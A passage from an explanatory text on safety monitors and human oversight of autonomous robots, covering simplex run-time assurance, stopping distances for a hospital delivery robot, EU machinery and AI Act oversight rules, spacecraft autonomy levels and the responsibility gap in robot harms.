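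*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex controller can propose any movement, but it controls the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold. The safety controller doesn't need to match the complex controller's abilities; on a delivery robot, for example, it only has to be able to stop the robot.

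The monitor has to switch to the safety controller early enough for it to keep the robot safe. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, from a smaller recovery region, from which the safety controller can always keep the robot safe. A robot moving at full speed toward a wall 1 cm away is still in the safe region, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a practical test. At each check, the monitor predicts whether the robot would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If not, the monitor switches immediately.

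### Stopping distance for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has a top speed of 2 m/s and a monitor that checks it every 0.1 seconds. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 m/s every second. (These numbers are invented.) At a steady speed v, the robot needs

distance to stop = v × (0.1 + 0.3) + v² ÷ (2 × 2)

At top speed this distance is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 m, so the monitor must brake as soon as an obstacle is 1.8 m away. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, the monitor must also allow for the distance the person covers while the robot stops.

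| Speed | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Gap needed if a person is walking toward the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.65 seconds | 1.30 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.90 seconds | 2.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.80 m | 1.40 seconds | 4.04 m |

At a corner where the robot can see only 1 m ahead, it would have to slow to about 1.35 m/s to stop in time for a parked trolley. To stop in time for someone who walks around the corner and never slows down, it could go no faster than 0.28 m/s. If a designer assumes that nobody will slow down, the robot will take corners so slowly that the hospital may decide it is not worth using.

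*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in designing such a system. Its method calculates every position a vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches if these overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes designs that correct the complex controller gradually. For example, the hospital robot's speed limit could be lowered as an obstacle gets closer, so that it makes fewer sudden stops.

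### What the monitor can't catch

The monitor relies on assumptions about the physical world. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, it still starts to brake 1.8 m from the obstacle. It uses up 0.8 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 1 m, and it hits the obstacle at

√(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 m/s.

The monitor also can't react to something the sensors or software have missed, as when Cruise's software failed to locate the woman under its car. If the monitor and the complex controller use the same faulty estimate, one error can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception as well, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that they are less likely to fail together.

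The original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out, the safety controller and the switching software must still run correctly. If all three share a computer, a crash could disable them together. The design also needs a safe condition to switch to, which a lander short of fuel may not have.

A harmful goal is harder to guard against. Suppose someone enters the wrong room number, and a hospital robot brings a patient another patient's medicine. The robot keeps to the speed limit and gives everyone enough space, so the monitor doesn't stop it. Engineers could add a check that compares the label on the medicine with the patient's wristband. But the software can check a goal only against the information it has, so the hospital still needs people to check the orders.

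### The standard for care robots

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard, alongside sharp edges and battery faults. A designer can reduce the risk by making wrong decisions rarer or by limiting the harm they can do, as a run-time monitor does.

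ISO's planned second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the scope to personal and commercial service robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the market has grown since 2014 and divided into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 but had not published the new edition by June 2026. The draft doesn't cover industrial or medical robots, so an assistive arm sold as a medical device would need to meet other standards.

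Manufacturers can choose whether to follow an ISO standard, unless a law or contract requires it.

### European rules for machines that move by themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to become binding on manufacturers on 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It would cover delivery robots in many hospitals and warehouses, but not road vehicles that fall under the EU's separate approval rules, such as driverless taxis.

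The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode that ensures all essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Annex III sets the main requirements:

- The machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both (section 3.3.3).
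- Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives an order (section 3.3).
- Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard (section 1.2.6).
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as one that learns, must not act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe (section 1.2.1).

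Section 3.2.4 requires the machine, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warns of danger. The supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. A supervisor could therefore send the hospital robot back to its charging bay, but apparently could not use the function to guide it past a bed in a corridor.

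The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. It is less clear whether a lost connection makes the function inactive. If it does, the robot would have to stop whenever it lost its signal in a lift, and a network failure could stop every robot in the building. The Waymo vehicles that stopped during a power cut showed how much trouble this can cause, so a hospital would need places where its robots could stop without blocking corridors.

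The regulation also addresses Bainbridge's concern about bored operators. Designers must avoid giving operators monitoring tasks that require long concentration. Where relevant, they must also ensure that an autonomous machine tells its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

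The dates and the treatment of machinery both changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. This was partly because of delays in writing the technical standards that companies need.

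The Omnibus also removed machinery from most of the AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

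The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about a year and a half before an equivalent of Article 14 does. The regulation's own rules on supervision will still apply, but a company designing a robot now can't know exactly what the later requirements will be.

Even then, the new requirements won't cover all AI in robots. Software that only makes a robot more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. On the hospital robot, software that detects people would probably count. Software that chooses the order of deliveries might be exempt, though the order can affect safety if one delivery is an urgent medicine.

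### Autonomy levels for spacecraft

European space engineers have long had to plan for periods without contact. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard developed by ESA, national space agencies and industry, replaced an edition from 2008. It applies to uncrewed spacecraft, and each mission adapts it to its own needs. It sets out four levels of autonomy for normal operations:

| Level | How the spacecraft operates |
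|---|---|
| E1 | People on the ground control it in real time, and it stores commands only for safety |
| E2 | It carries out a schedule of commands written on the ground |
| E3 | It responds to events and runs procedures stored on board |
| E4 | It replans its activities to meet goals |

Perseverance is a NASA rover, so this standard doesn't govern it, but its onboard planner would fall somewhere between E3 and E4. Even an E4 spacecraft doesn't necessarily choose its own goals. The standard treats data storage and fault handling separately, which partly avoids the problem of describing a whole machine with one number.

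The accompanying requirements matter more than the level. A deep-space craft must typically be able to work normally without contact for ten days plus the longest period when the Sun blocks communication. For Mars, where that period is around two weeks, the total is about 24 days. Each mission must also set a minimum number of hours to allow people on the ground to respond to a problem, and the spacecraft must not depend on a faster reply.

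People on the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it back on. The spacecraft must report every significant action it takes by itself. Software that detects failures must be independent of the normal control software, for example by using different sensors. An independent check might have helped Schiaparelli, whose software relied on a wrong estimate of its tilt.

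A spacecraft can by default enter safe mode, its fallback state, without permission, but it must recover under ground control. This division of authority makes sense when stopping is much safer than continuing. Cruise's car, by contrast, started moving again before anyone could check why it had stopped.

### Oversight when nobody can answer in time

A stop button is of little use for a rover on Mars, because the command from Earth would arrive long after the rover had met the hazard. People can still oversee such a robot, but mostly before and after it acts.

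Before the robot starts, people can limit its task, area, speed and force, and decide who may change those limits. A limit takes effect without delay, and a general limit, such as one on speed, reduces harm even from collisions nobody foresaw.

To help people find out later what happened, a log should record what the robot's sensors measured, which options it rejected, which limits took effect and how it finally moved. Under the European Union's machinery rules, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. They must also make it possible to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies. These provisions don't give an injured person access to the data, although other laws might.

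Someone also has to review the logs, and a robot can log far more decisions than anyone can read. If a robot makes 10,000 decisions in a week and one is seriously wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has only a 3 percent chance of finding it. Software can help by flagging sudden stops, near misses and decisions close to a limit. But it would probably miss medicine delivered smoothly to the wrong patient, so reviewers also need reports from the people the robot affects.

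If a review finds a problem, someone must have the power to revoke the robot's authority to decide for itself, which can prevent another accident. Revoking it is easier if the robot can still do some of its work without the autonomous function. For example, Perseverance's team could switch off AutoNav and plan short drives themselves. A hospital that has no other way to deliver medicines may hesitate to switch off its robots, even when it has good reason to.

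These measures give people less control over each action than live supervision does, so they are a poor substitute when a mistake would be permanent and the robot can safely wait.

### The responsibility gap

If a robot causes harm while acting without human approval, it may be unclear who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some learning machines the answer is nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

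1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior.
2. A machine that learns while in use can change the rules it follows, so its maker and operator can't fully predict or control what it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for some of its actions.
4. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
5. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

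Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. He added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that the programmers can't fairly be held responsible, because they may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes and they don't control what it later chooses. The commanding officer doesn't control its choice of targets either, and the machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

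One reply is to reject the first premise, because people are often responsible for things they couldn't predict in detail. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but knows it might bite someone and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, whoever sets the limits of a robot's authority remains responsible for those limits. Suppose the hospital robot learns a new route and hits a patient at a blind corner while moving at 2 m/s. Its engineers may not have been able to predict the route, but they knew the robot would meet blind corners and could have made it slow down at them.

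This reply works well when someone set the robot's limits carelessly. It is less convincing when everyone took reasonable precautions and the robot still caused unforeseeable harm. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, as with some accidents involving ordinary machines. But somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the victim and change the robot, and the law can make a company pay without proof that it was at fault. Sparrow could answer that compensation is not enough for deaths in war, so the reply is stronger for a hospital robot than for a weapon.

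Another difficulty is that several people usually set the limits. The manufacturer designs the monitor, the hospital chooses where the robot works, and a supervisor restarts it after a stop. Each may assume that someone else has checked the corner. The European Union's machinery rules settle part of this by requiring the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and specify the intended working area in the instructions. A hospital that used the robot outside that area would bear more of the responsibility. Someone who changes a machine after sale in a way that creates a new hazard can also take on the manufacturer's duties.

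The people who set the limits may also try to blame whoever was supervising. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Suppose one person supervises 40 hospital robots and gets a warning half a second before a collision. The supervisor has formal authority to stop the robot but no realistic chance to use it. Most of the responsibility should then fall on whoever decided that one person could supervise 40 robots, or relied on a warning that came too late.
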